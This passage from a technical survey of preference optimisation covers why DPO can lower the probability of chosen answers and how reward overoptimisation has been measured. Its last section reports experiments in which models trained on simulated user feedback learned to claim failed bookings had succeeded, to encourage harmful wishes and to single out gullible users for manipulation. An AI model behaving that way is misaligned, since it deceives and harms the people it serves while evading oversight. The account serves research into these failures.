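| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Model 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.18 |

Both trained models make the chosen answer ten times as likely as the rejected one, up from twice as likely before training. This fivefold increase makes the difference inside σ equal to ln 5 ≈ 1.61 and the loss 0.18 for both models. The designers want Model 1. Model 2 gives the chosen answer a quarter as often as before training, and 89% of the time it gives an answer that was not part of any comparison.

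### What one training step does

DPO training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the network's weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Let $m$ be the difference inside σ, and let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities: the directions in which changing the weights raises the log-probability of the chosen and the rejected answer fastest. For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

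$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_w-g_l)$$

Each step therefore moves the weights along $g_w-g_l$. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) shows that the factor σ(−m), which scales the step, is 1/2 at the start of training and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. It is 1/6 for the two trained models in the table. The reference model affects only this factor, so no part of the gradient pulls the chosen answer back towards its reference probability.

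The two gradients act on the same weights, so the part of a step that lowers the rejected answer can lower the chosen answer too. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this *gradient entanglement*. They show that a small step changes the log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

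where $C$ is positive and the inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ is large when the gradients are long and point the same way. The chosen answer loses probability when the inner product exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$.

For example, suppose a network has only two weights, with $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$. The inner product is 2, so the chosen answer's log-probability changes by $C(1-2)=-C$ and the rejected answer's by $C(2-5)=-3C$. The gap between them grows by $2C$ and the loss falls, even though both answers become less likely.

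The chosen answer can fall in probability this way only if the rejected answer has the longer gradient. If the rejected answer's gradient is twice as long, the chosen answer falls whenever the cosine of the angle between the two gradients exceeds 1/2. If the chosen answer has the longer gradient, a large enough cosine makes both answers more likely instead, which is a problem when the rejected answer is unsafe.

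Yuan and colleagues often found a larger gradient for the rejected answer than for the preferred one. This may be partly due to SFT. When a token has probability $p$, raising its logit (the raw number that enters the softmax) raises its log-probability at the rate $1-p$. Tokens that SFT has made nearly certain therefore have small gradients, while the less familiar tokens of a rejected answer have large ones. Yuan and colleagues also prove for simplified models that the inner product of the two answers' gradients grows as the answers share more tokens. This inner product can be large for whole answers even when it is small or negative at individual tokens.

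If every possible answer had its own adjustable logit, a DPO step on one pair would always make the chosen answer more likely. The step would raise the chosen answer's logit, lower the rejected answer's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged. The chosen answer's log-probability would then rise at a rate proportional to $1-\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)$, which is always positive. So the DPO loss allows the chosen answer's probability to fall, but does not cause this by itself. The fall must come from weights shared between answers or from other comparisons in the data.

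### Too few constraints

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *C-3DPO* that the preferred answer can become less likely because each pair has two unknown probabilities, but the loss supplies only one equation, which fixes only their ratio. In their example, the reference probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, and the loss is lowest when the chosen answer is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 meet this condition, and so do 0.001 and 0.00005. (The paper prints the last figure as 0.0002, which would make the ratio 5.) The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, but both can shrink towards zero without changing the loss, as long as their ratio stays the same.

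The example assumes some doubt about the label, so the best model predicts the labeller's choice with probability 10/11. DPO normally treats labels as certain, in which case the loss for a single pair has no minimum and keeps falling as the ratio grows. The final ratio then depends on when training stops, but it still doesn't determine the two individual probabilities.

Rafailov and colleagues extend the argument to a whole dataset. They represent each comparison as a vector with one entry for every possible answer to every prompt: +1 for the chosen answer, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for the rest. The loss depends on the model only through the inner product of each vector with the change in log-probabilities. A change in the *null space*, meaning that its inner product with every comparison vector is zero, does not affect the loss. Many such changes exist because possible answers vastly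 outnumber comparisons. For example, if neither answer in a pair appears in another comparison, both log-probabilities can fall by the same amount, and the freed probability can go to answers outside the data.

Their simplest case has three answers and two contradictory comparisons, in which the first answer beats the second once and loses to it once. If the reference model gives these two answers equal probability, every model that does the same minimizes the loss. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) are optimal, but so are (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) and, in the limit, (0, 0, 1), where the model always gives the third answer, which nobody judged. The loss has a minimum because the comparisons contradict each other, but even without a contradiction it doesn't determine how much total probability the compared answers get, as Models 1 and 2 show.

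Better data of the same kind would not stop DPO from allowing probability to move to answers outside the comparisons. In a counterexample from *Preference learning made easy* (2025), the starting model generates the compared answers, no labels contradict each other and the number of comparisons is unlimited. Answer A is better than B, and both are far better than C, which never appears in the comparisons. A model can correctly rank A above B and still put most of its probability on C. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that if a model minimises the DPO loss, it will still do so after the probabilities of all the compared answers to a prompt are scaled down by the same factor and the remainder is distributed over the other answers in any way. The RLHF objective, by contrast, has a single optimum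 for a given reward.

These arguments show that a model with a much less likely chosen answer can fit the comparisons equally well, but not that training will produce such a model. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a small recurrent network that picks one of three branches at each step through a tree. They first trained the network on the preferred path with SFT, then on a single comparison. Paths outside the comparison gained substantial probability, while the two compared paths lost it. But the network uses the same weights for every path, so entangled gradients could also explain this result.

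### Starting from a model that imitates the chosen answers

Some fall may simply follow from the usual order of training, in which SFT comes first. Developers often use the chosen answers themselves for SFT. If it succeeds completely, the reference model produces answers in the same proportions as the chosen answers in the data. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average change in the chosen answers' log-probability is then

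$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right]\approx-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

This is the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's answers, whereas the RLHF penalty averages over the trained model's. Any change to the model makes the forward KL divergence positive and therefore lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers.

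The average log-probability of the chosen answers can fall even as the model improves. Suppose that the chosen answer to a prompt is A in 70% of comparisons and B in 30%, and that SFT has taught the model these proportions. If DPO shifts the model to 90% A and 10% B, the average log-probability of the chosen answers drops by 0.15, even though the model now gives the more popular answer more often. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that some fall may even be necessary for improvement, although in their experiments performance declined once the fall passed a certain size.

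If SFT used different answers, or stopped before the model matched the chosen ones, DPO could still move the model towards the chosen answers and raise their average log-probability. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) therefore overstates this line of reasoning when it summarises it as showing that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of the chosen answer. The argument also does not identify which answers gain probability, so it cannot be used to distinguish benign displacement from catastrophic displacement.

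### Answers with similar internal representations

Razin and colleagues look for the cause in how the network computes its logits. A language model turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the *hidden embedding*. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary also has a vector, the *unembedding* $W_z$, and the token's logit is the inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$. The researchers treat both kinds of vector as directly trainable and assume infinitely small training steps. The first assumption is a simplification, because in a real network the hidden embeddings come from shared layers and cannot change independently.

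When the two answers are single tokens, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. This can favour a word of opposite meaning. Suppose, for example, that labellers prefer "No" to "Never" and that "Yes" is the only other token. The first coordinate of each unembedding measures how negative the word is. The hidden embedding starts at zero, so all three tokens are equally likely.

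| Token | Unembedding | Inner product with $W_{\text{No}}-W_{\text{Never}}$ | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Never (rejected) | (2, 1) | −3 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | 2 | 0.33 | 0.77 |

Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (−1, −1). This difference points away from negation and towards "Yes" because "Never" is the more strongly negative word. The last column shows the probabilities after training has moved the hidden embedding by half of this difference, with the unembeddings held fixed. At β = 1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, but "No" becomes half as likely.

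Their first theorem gives the rate at which the chosen token's log-probability changes. It is proportional to

$$U-(1-\pi_w+\pi_l)\,\langle W_{y_w},W_{y_l}\rangle-\sum_{z\neq y_w,y_l}\pi_z\,\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

where $\pi_w$, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_z$ are the current probabilities of the tokens. The term $U$ is never negative and collects the upward pushes, including one that comes from training the unembeddings. Two things can outweigh it. The chosen and rejected tokens may have similar unembeddings, which makes the first inner product large. Or other likely tokens may align with the difference between them, as "Yes" does in the example. At the start of the example $U$ is 7/3 and the two downward terms are 2 and 2/3, so the chosen token falls.

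A second theorem describes which other tokens gain probability. Each token's log-probability changes in proportion to the inner product of its vector with $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, plus an amount common to all tokens. If the chosen and rejected tokens are nearly alike, subtracting their vectors removes most of what they share, so the tokens this difference favours need not resemble the chosen one.

For answers of many tokens, a third theorem adds the hidden embeddings at each position. Lowering the tokens of the rejected answer changes their unembeddings, and this change carries over to the chosen answer wherever the hidden embeddings of the two answers are similar. The strength of each such effect depends on a coefficient between −2 and 2, which Razin and colleagues calculate from the model's token probabilities. They found the coefficients to be mostly positive in three open models and two preference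 datasets. Setting them all to 1 gives the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2,\qquad H_w=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the chosen answer's $k$-th token, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is the inner product of the two answers' summed embeddings, minus the squared length of the chosen answer's sum. A higher score indicates more similar answers and, according to the theory, a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The formula has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients, but the score needs only one pass through the network for each answer.

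The score also depends on length. For Meta's Llama-3-8B model and the UltraFeedback preference dataset, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different answers were positive, so a longer rejected answer tends to raise the score by adding more terms. Razin and colleagues filter data with a length-normalised version of the score.

Other researchers had suspected that similar answers cause displacement, though *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that they measured similarity in different ways. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. Two answers can differ in a single word and still have different hidden embeddings, or share few words and have similar ones.

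The theorems describe the rate of change at a given moment of training on a single pair. Razin and colleagues show that training on more pairs can make the chosen answer's probability fall faster. This happens, as expected, when the same answer is the rejected one in another pair, but sometimes also when the other pairs are quite different. For long answers, the theory cannot generally predict whether the lost probability will go to good or bad alternatives.

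### A penalty that covers only the answers in the data

In RLHF, the KL penalty covers every possible answer. Pipano and colleagues prove that an altered objective, in which the penalty covers only the answers in a prompt's preference pairs, leads to the same DPO loss. Minimising the loss may therefore solve the altered problem instead of the intended one.

KL divergence is a sum of terms $\pi_{\text{ref}}\cdot t\log t$, where $t$ is an answer's probability divided by its reference probability. Each term is lowest, and negative, at $t=1/e\approx0.37$, not at $t=1$. Under the full penalty, the answers cannot all move to this point, because their probabilities must add up to one. The altered penalty lets all the compared answers move there, because other answers can take up the freed probability without increasing the penalty.

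One can derive the optimum of the altered objective by asking when it no longer pays to move probability between a compared answer with reward $r$ and the best answer outside the data, whose reward is $\hat r$. The balance is $r-\beta(\log t+1)=\hat r$, which gives

$$t=e^{(r-\hat r)/\beta-1}$$

If $\hat r$ is at least as high as the reward of every compared answer, then $t\le 1/e$ for all of them, so both the chosen and the rejected answer end up with at most 37% of their reference probability. For the reference model in the first table, with β = 1, rewards of 1 and 0 for the chosen and rejected answers, and an outside answer that also has a reward of 1, the chosen answer falls from 0.40 to 0.15, and outside answers end up with 0.83 in total. The chosen answer can gain probability only if its reward exceeds $\hat r$ by more than β.

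Pipano and colleagues consider the condition mild, since the data usually contain two answers to a prompt and leave out countless others. Asadi and colleagues had proved a similar result for ordinary DPO, which Pipano and colleagues generalise to other penalties. Their result covers only optimal solutions, not the path training takes. The ordinary RLHF optimum also minimises the DPO loss when there are enough comparisons, and training need not reach the solution with the 1/e bound. Where training ends up depends on the starting model, how the network generalises and when training stops.

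### Rare answers and chance labels

All the explanations so far take the labels as given. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) studies answers that appear so rarely in the data that a chance label determines whether training favors them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer whose reward is 1 point lower than the alternative's is still preferred in 27% of comparisons. Such results average out over many comparisons, but a rare answer may appear in only one.

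In *Type I reward hacking*, a poor answer looks good because it won by chance. Suppose A beats B in 99 comparisons out of 100, and C, a worse answer, appears only once and beats A by luck. No comparison counts against C, so the loss keeps falling as C becomes more likely relative to A. A can then lose most of its probability even though labellers chose it in nearly all of its comparisons. With a larger β, the gap between C and A needs to grow less for the same reduction in loss, but the loss still falls as the gap grows.

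*Type II reward hacking*, the reverse case, occurs when the reference model already favours an excellent answer that appears once in the data and loses by chance. DPO then lowers that answer's probability, making a good model worse. The effect on users may be the same as that of likelihood displacement, although Razin and colleagues' definition excludes this case because the answer that becomes less likely is labelled "rejected".

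Rashidinejad and Tian prove that both types of reward hacking can happen in small problems with one prompt, three possible answers and true rewards between 0 and 1. They limit how strongly the trained model can favour one answer over another, so their examples don't depend on infinitely large logits. In the Type I example, the data covers the best answer well, but DPO still falls more than 0.15 short of the best achievable average reward with probability at least $1/(e(1+e))$, or about 10%. In the Type II example, the reference model is already the best available, and DPO lowers its average reward by more than 0.1 with the same minimum probability. Both results hold for every positive β.

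The factor $1/(1+e)$ in that bound is the 27% chance that the worse answer wins. The factor $1/e$ matches the chance that an answer expected to appear once in the data appears exactly once. On this reading, collecting more comparisons helps only if the rare answers also appear in more comparisons. The propositions prove that such cases exist but do not show that they are common in real preference data.

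The DPO loss also has no explicit gradient signal to raise the probability of a high-reward answer that appears in no preference pair, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out. Missing answers can still gain probability as a side effect, whether they are good or bad. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports that DPO raised the probability of one such answer from 0.11 to 0.23 in an artificial problem with eight prompts and eight answers.

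### Where the explanations conflict

Some of these accounts are compatible, since overlapping gradients can lower the chosen answer's probability when the loss has no constraint to prevent it. Other claims cannot all be true in general.

Razin and colleagues trained models on one randomly selected prompt with single-token answers and still found displacement, including in base models that had not gone through SFT. Prior SFT on the chosen answers can therefore contribute to displacement but is not required for it. Long answers and large datasets, which earlier papers had blamed, are not required either. A lack of model capacity also seems unnecessary, since the effect appeared in a model with 8 billion parameters trained on a single pair.

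Razin and colleagues also dispute the *squeezing effect*, which Ren and Sutherland described in 2024 and which *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) still lists among the known dynamics of DPO. Lowering a rejected token's log-probability by gradient descent raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of the freed probability goes to tokens that were already likely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise proves that probability may shift to answers that SFT had made likely. Ren and Sutherland derived the effect for a linear model with fixed hidden embeddings. Razin and colleagues prove that DPO never lowers the chosen token's probability in that setting, because raising the chosen token's log-probability lowers the other tokens' logits by the same amounts and cancels the effect. Squeezing may still influence where probability goes in a real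 network, but it does not on its own explain why the chosen answer becomes less likely.

Researchers disagree more sharply about whether training on a single pair can make the chosen answer less likely. Kim and colleagues prove that one gradient step makes an answer more likely if it wins more often in the data than the model predicts, which would always be true of the chosen answer in a single pair. In their experiment with one pair, the chosen answer did become more likely after one step, and many chosen answers became less likely only when they trained on a whole batch. They attribute the fall to similarities in meaning between answers in different pairs. However, their formula for the change contains only the square of an answer's own gradient and leaves out its overlap with the gradient of the rejected answer. Yuan and colleagues' condition includes this overlap, and it allows the chosen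 answer's probability to rise or fall even with a single pair. The results of the two experiments can therefore both be right, but Kim and colleagues' theorem cannot hold for every network with shared weights.

Researchers also disagree about why DPO favours answers outside the data. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* attributes this to training on a fixed dataset. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers declined under DPO but stayed high under a modified loss, and concludes that the form of the loss is partly responsible. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) doubts that the loss is the main cause and gives more weight to how PPO keeps the model near the reference. It proves that an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero under DPO, but this offers little protection in practice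 because the softmax gives every possible answer a positive probability.

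## Experiments in which another model stands in for the human judge

Theory shows that strong optimisation can make answers worse, but not how much optimisation this takes in a real language model. To find out, researchers have to measure answer quality at many points in training and for many reward models, which is expensive with human judges. Estimating one win rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 judgements, so a curve with 50 such points takes 125,000.

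Many researchers therefore replace the human judges with another model. In the usual design, a large reward model supplies the gold reward and labels preference pairs, and a smaller proxy reward model learns from these labels. The researchers then optimise answers against the proxy and score the results with the large model. The large model can label as many pairs as they need, and it always gives the same answer the same score. Its score also defines quality within the experiment, so a gap between the two scores reflects the proxy's errors, not uncertainty about what people wanted.

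### Gold reward rises, peaks and falls

Gao and colleagues used this design in 2022 to measure overoptimisation. Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. GPT-3 series models that had already gone through SFT generated pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts. The gold model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one always became the chosen answer. The researchers used 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons to train the proxies and the other 10,000 to test them. They set the SFT model's average score to zero and expressed gold reward in standard deviations.

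They then optimised against each proxy, either with best-of-n or with PPO. Proxy reward kept rising, while gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas describe the gold reward, with $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the reference model:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and across proxies. Roughly, *a* sets how fast gold reward grows early on, and *b* sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gains. The peak is where the slope is zero, so $a-2bd=0$ for best-of-n and $a-b-b\log d=0$ for reinforcement learning, which gives the following results.

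| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance *d* at the peak | $a/(2b)$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

With illustrative constants of $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at $d=2$, one standard deviation above its starting value. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to drawing about 150 answers. The gain disappears at 16 nats, or about 24 million answers. For reinforcement learning with $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the gold reward peaks at 7.4 nats, 1.36 standard deviations above its starting value, and the gain disappears at 55 nats.

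Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several on the data rather than deriving them from theory. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it probably fails near the start of training. They settled on the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to $n=1{,}000$ (5.9 nats, or $d=2.43$), and it then accurately predicted new gold scores up to $n=60{,}000$ (10 nats, or $d=3.16$). This tested the formula only slightly beyond the original range, since 60 times as many draws increased *d* by only 30%.

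The proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to *d*, but no simple formula fitted it well. Developers also can't use it to find the gold reward's peak, because it keeps rising when the gold reward falls. They would need gold scores to fit *a* and *b*, and real projects can get those only from people.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are less regular. Gao and colleagues list the answers that best-of-n selected with a 12-million-parameter proxy for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

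| *n* | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten draws were enough to find the right answer, and further draws replaced it with wrong ones that the proxy scored higher.

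### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while *b* fell steadily as the proxies grew. With *a* fixed, a smaller *b* moves the peak further out and, as long as *b* is less than *a*, raises it. If *b* drops from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example above, the peak moves from 7.4 to 20 nats and its height grows from 1.36 to 1.79. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly with size, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size. (The caption to their plot of these predictions gives the formula $a/(2b)$, but that is the position of the peak, not its height.)

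More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons was no substitute for adding new ones. A proxy trained for four passes over 2,000 comparisons had a test loss of 0.684, barely below the 0.693 of random guessing, while one trained for a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons reached 0.655. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons than small ones to cross the threshold. Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts other findings within OpenAI and may be peculiar to their set-up.

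The size of the language model made less difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, since its answers were better to begin with. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same, which suggests that the larger model did not exploit the proxy's errors sooner. This comparison covers only two sizes.

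Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a KL penalty. When they added one, the model reached a higher proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but its gold reward at that divergence was the same as without the penalty. The penalty only made the model settle at a smaller divergence, much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend strongly on the training settings.

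They also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels during training. Suppose developers train a new proxy $k$ times and cover a distance of $d/k$ with each. If *a* and *b* stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k)$$

Each new proxy starts near the beginning of its own curve, where gold reward grows fastest. Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and it cannot hold for large $k$, because it would allow unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds.

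### How data and divergence jointly limit the gains

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how *a* and *b* depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one in a paper of September 2026. According to their law, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developers allow.

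The law is a simplified form of their upper bound, described earlier. The square root appears because the best of $m$ independent draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the average. A budget of $K$ nats is enough to select the best of about $e^K$ answers, if the comparisons cover that many.

A gain that depends on data alone grows only as the square root of $\log M$. To double it, developers would have to multiply $\log M$ by four, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

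The full bound also contains $p$, the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of this bound. For $M=100{,}000$, their construction compares every pair among 447 answers, which uses 99,681 comparisons and ranks all 447. The growth is of the same kind when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and are therefore sometimes wrong, because each answer takes part in hundreds of comparisons and the errors average out.

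They advise increasing $K$ in step with $\log(pM)$. Ten times as much data would justify 2.3 more nats of divergence. A developer who allows less may miss gains, and one who allows more risks overoptimisation. The advice covers only the rate of increase, not the starting point, because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset.

To test the law, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts that users had submitted to a public site for comparing chatbots, had a 4-billion-parameter model write 600 answers to each, and paired the answers to get up to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained proxy, they applied best-of-n to 128 other prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt (8.0 nats), and recorded the highest average gold reward at any *n*.

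With the smallest proxy, the peaks closely followed the predicted growth in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, which accounted for 99.2% of the variation between training sets of different sizes. Growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ accounted for 80.3% and growth in proportion to $M$ for 57.1%, so the experiment clearly rules out both. It hardly distinguishes $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, which accounted for 99.0%, because between 600 and 300,000 comparisons the two curves, once rescaled, never differ by more than about 4% of their range. Statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, but $\log M$ fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels.

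The pattern also appeared when the researchers reweighted the 8,192 answers by the formula for the RLHF optimum instead of picking one. They did not train a language model against any of the proxies, so the law remains untested for PPO. The law fitted even though the gold rewards did not exactly follow the normal distribution that the theory assumes.

The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two in the smallest training set to a thousand in the largest. The improvement could therefore have come from either the larger number of comparisons or the greater variety of prompts. The fits also concern only the height of the peak, so they do not test whether the best $K$ rises in step with $\log M$, which the practical advice depends on.

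### Win rates under DPO and its relatives

DPO has no separate reward model, so researchers cannot plot a proxy reward against a gold reward in the same way. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues instead plotted the quality of a model's summaries against its KL divergence from the reference model. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 preference pairs of Reddit summaries, after SFT on the same dataset. A version of GPT-4 acted as the judge, comparing each model's summaries of 256 new posts with summaries from the dataset. The researchers randomised the order of the two summaries because such judges tend to favour a particular position.

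The researchers compared DPO with two related methods, IPO (identity preference optimisation) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). All three depend on the margin $m$, the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's, but they use different losses:

$$\text{DPO: }-\log\sigma(m)\qquad\text{IPO: }(m-1)^2\qquad\text{SLiC: }\max(0,\,1-m)$$

The DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The SLiC loss reaches zero at a margin of 1 and stays there, while the IPO loss rises again beyond 1, which pushes the margin back toward 1.

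The researchers tested three methods at three model sizes and seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations. As β decreased and the KL divergence grew, win rates first rose and then fell for all three methods. Many runs with a small β did best after only about 23,000 pairs, or 25% of a single pass through the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The timing of this peak is approximate because the researchers evaluated only four checkpoints before the end of each run. They saw a similar decline for DPO and SLiC with another model, Gemma-2-2B, on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue.

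IPO overoptimised less than the other two methods and stayed closer to the reference model at the same β. With 6.9 billion parameters, it showed little or no decline. Of the model sizes tested, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest from its reference model and began to deteriorate almost immediately. This differs from what Gao and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible because their proxy was a separate network that stayed the same when the language model grew. Under DPO, the language model also supplies the implicit reward, so the proxy grows with it.

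Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao's formula for reinforcement learning to the win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. However, a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the data show a hump but do not determine its exact shape.

The usual training metrics did not reveal the decline. For DPO and SLiC, a model's win rate had little or no relation to its loss, or to how often its implicit reward ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and there was no relation among models of the same size. A length penalty did not prevent overoptimisation.

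The researchers also plotted win rates against the fall in the log-probability of chosen answers, averaged over held-out pairs. The curve had the same hump. Models whose chosen answers had become somewhat less likely wrote better summaries than models that had barely changed, but larger falls accompanied worse summaries. The experiment cannot show that the fall caused either the improvement or the decline, because a smaller β or longer training changes the KL divergence, the probabilities and the summaries together.

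In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the same judge labelled the training data and evaluated the results. Here people labelled the pairs and GPT-4 judged the results, so part of the decline could reflect a difference between their preferences. The evaluation also used only 256 posts, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The evidence for the hump is therefore the pattern across many runs, not the difference between any two checkpoints.

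### Simulated users who reward bad answers

Developers can also train a model on feedback from its users, such as a thumbs up or thumbs down. Unlike with paid labellers, the model often has information about these users, from the current conversation or notes on earlier ones. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model learns when some users reward harmful answers. The study used simulated users because exposing real people to such a model would have been costly and possibly unethical.

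The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta had trained to avoid harmful answers. In each round, the model held conversations that began with prompts from a pool of 128,000. Another copy of Llama, or GPT-4o-mini in one of the settings, played the user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the model on these with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which learns from single answers marked good or bad and doesn't need paired answers. Then they repeated the process with the updated model.

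The prompts covered four settings. In each, the simulated users tended to reward something that was bad for them or for others.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about personal problems | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket, table or room | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
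| Advice on a risky action | An answer after which the user took the risk and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme, although the starting model had shown almost none of it except in the advice and politics settings. Williams and colleagues had not expected this, because KTO can reinforce only what the model already produces by chance. Small differences between initially harmless answers were apparently enough to start the process. Three sizes of Google's Gemma-2, up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. In preliminary experiments, models trained only to imitate the highest-rated conversations became more harmful too, but more slowly and less reliably.

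In the setting about personal problems, the researchers then made most users reward sensible advice. Only a small group, whom they call *gameable*, still rewarded encouragement. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while advising everyone else appropriately.

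This is expected from the RLHF objective, because its optimum is separate for each prompt. The notes were part of the prompt, so a flaw in one group's ratings need not change the answers to anyone else. Average quality then hardly changes, and a reader of 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a gameable user.

The model also learned to tell the groups apart when the notes did not mention gullibility and the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others blue. In another version, both groups started with identical prompts, and the model could learn about users only from their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with others. Half of the users in these tests were gameable. Williams and colleagues expect the two percentages to depend on this share, since a model that cannot identify a user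 gets the highest average reward by assuming the user is of the more common kind.

Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. Mixing in standard safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the harm, but no version of this filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming false successes but more often talked users out of booking. GPT-4o-mini often missed this subtler behaviour, even though its instructions described hiding an error as deception.

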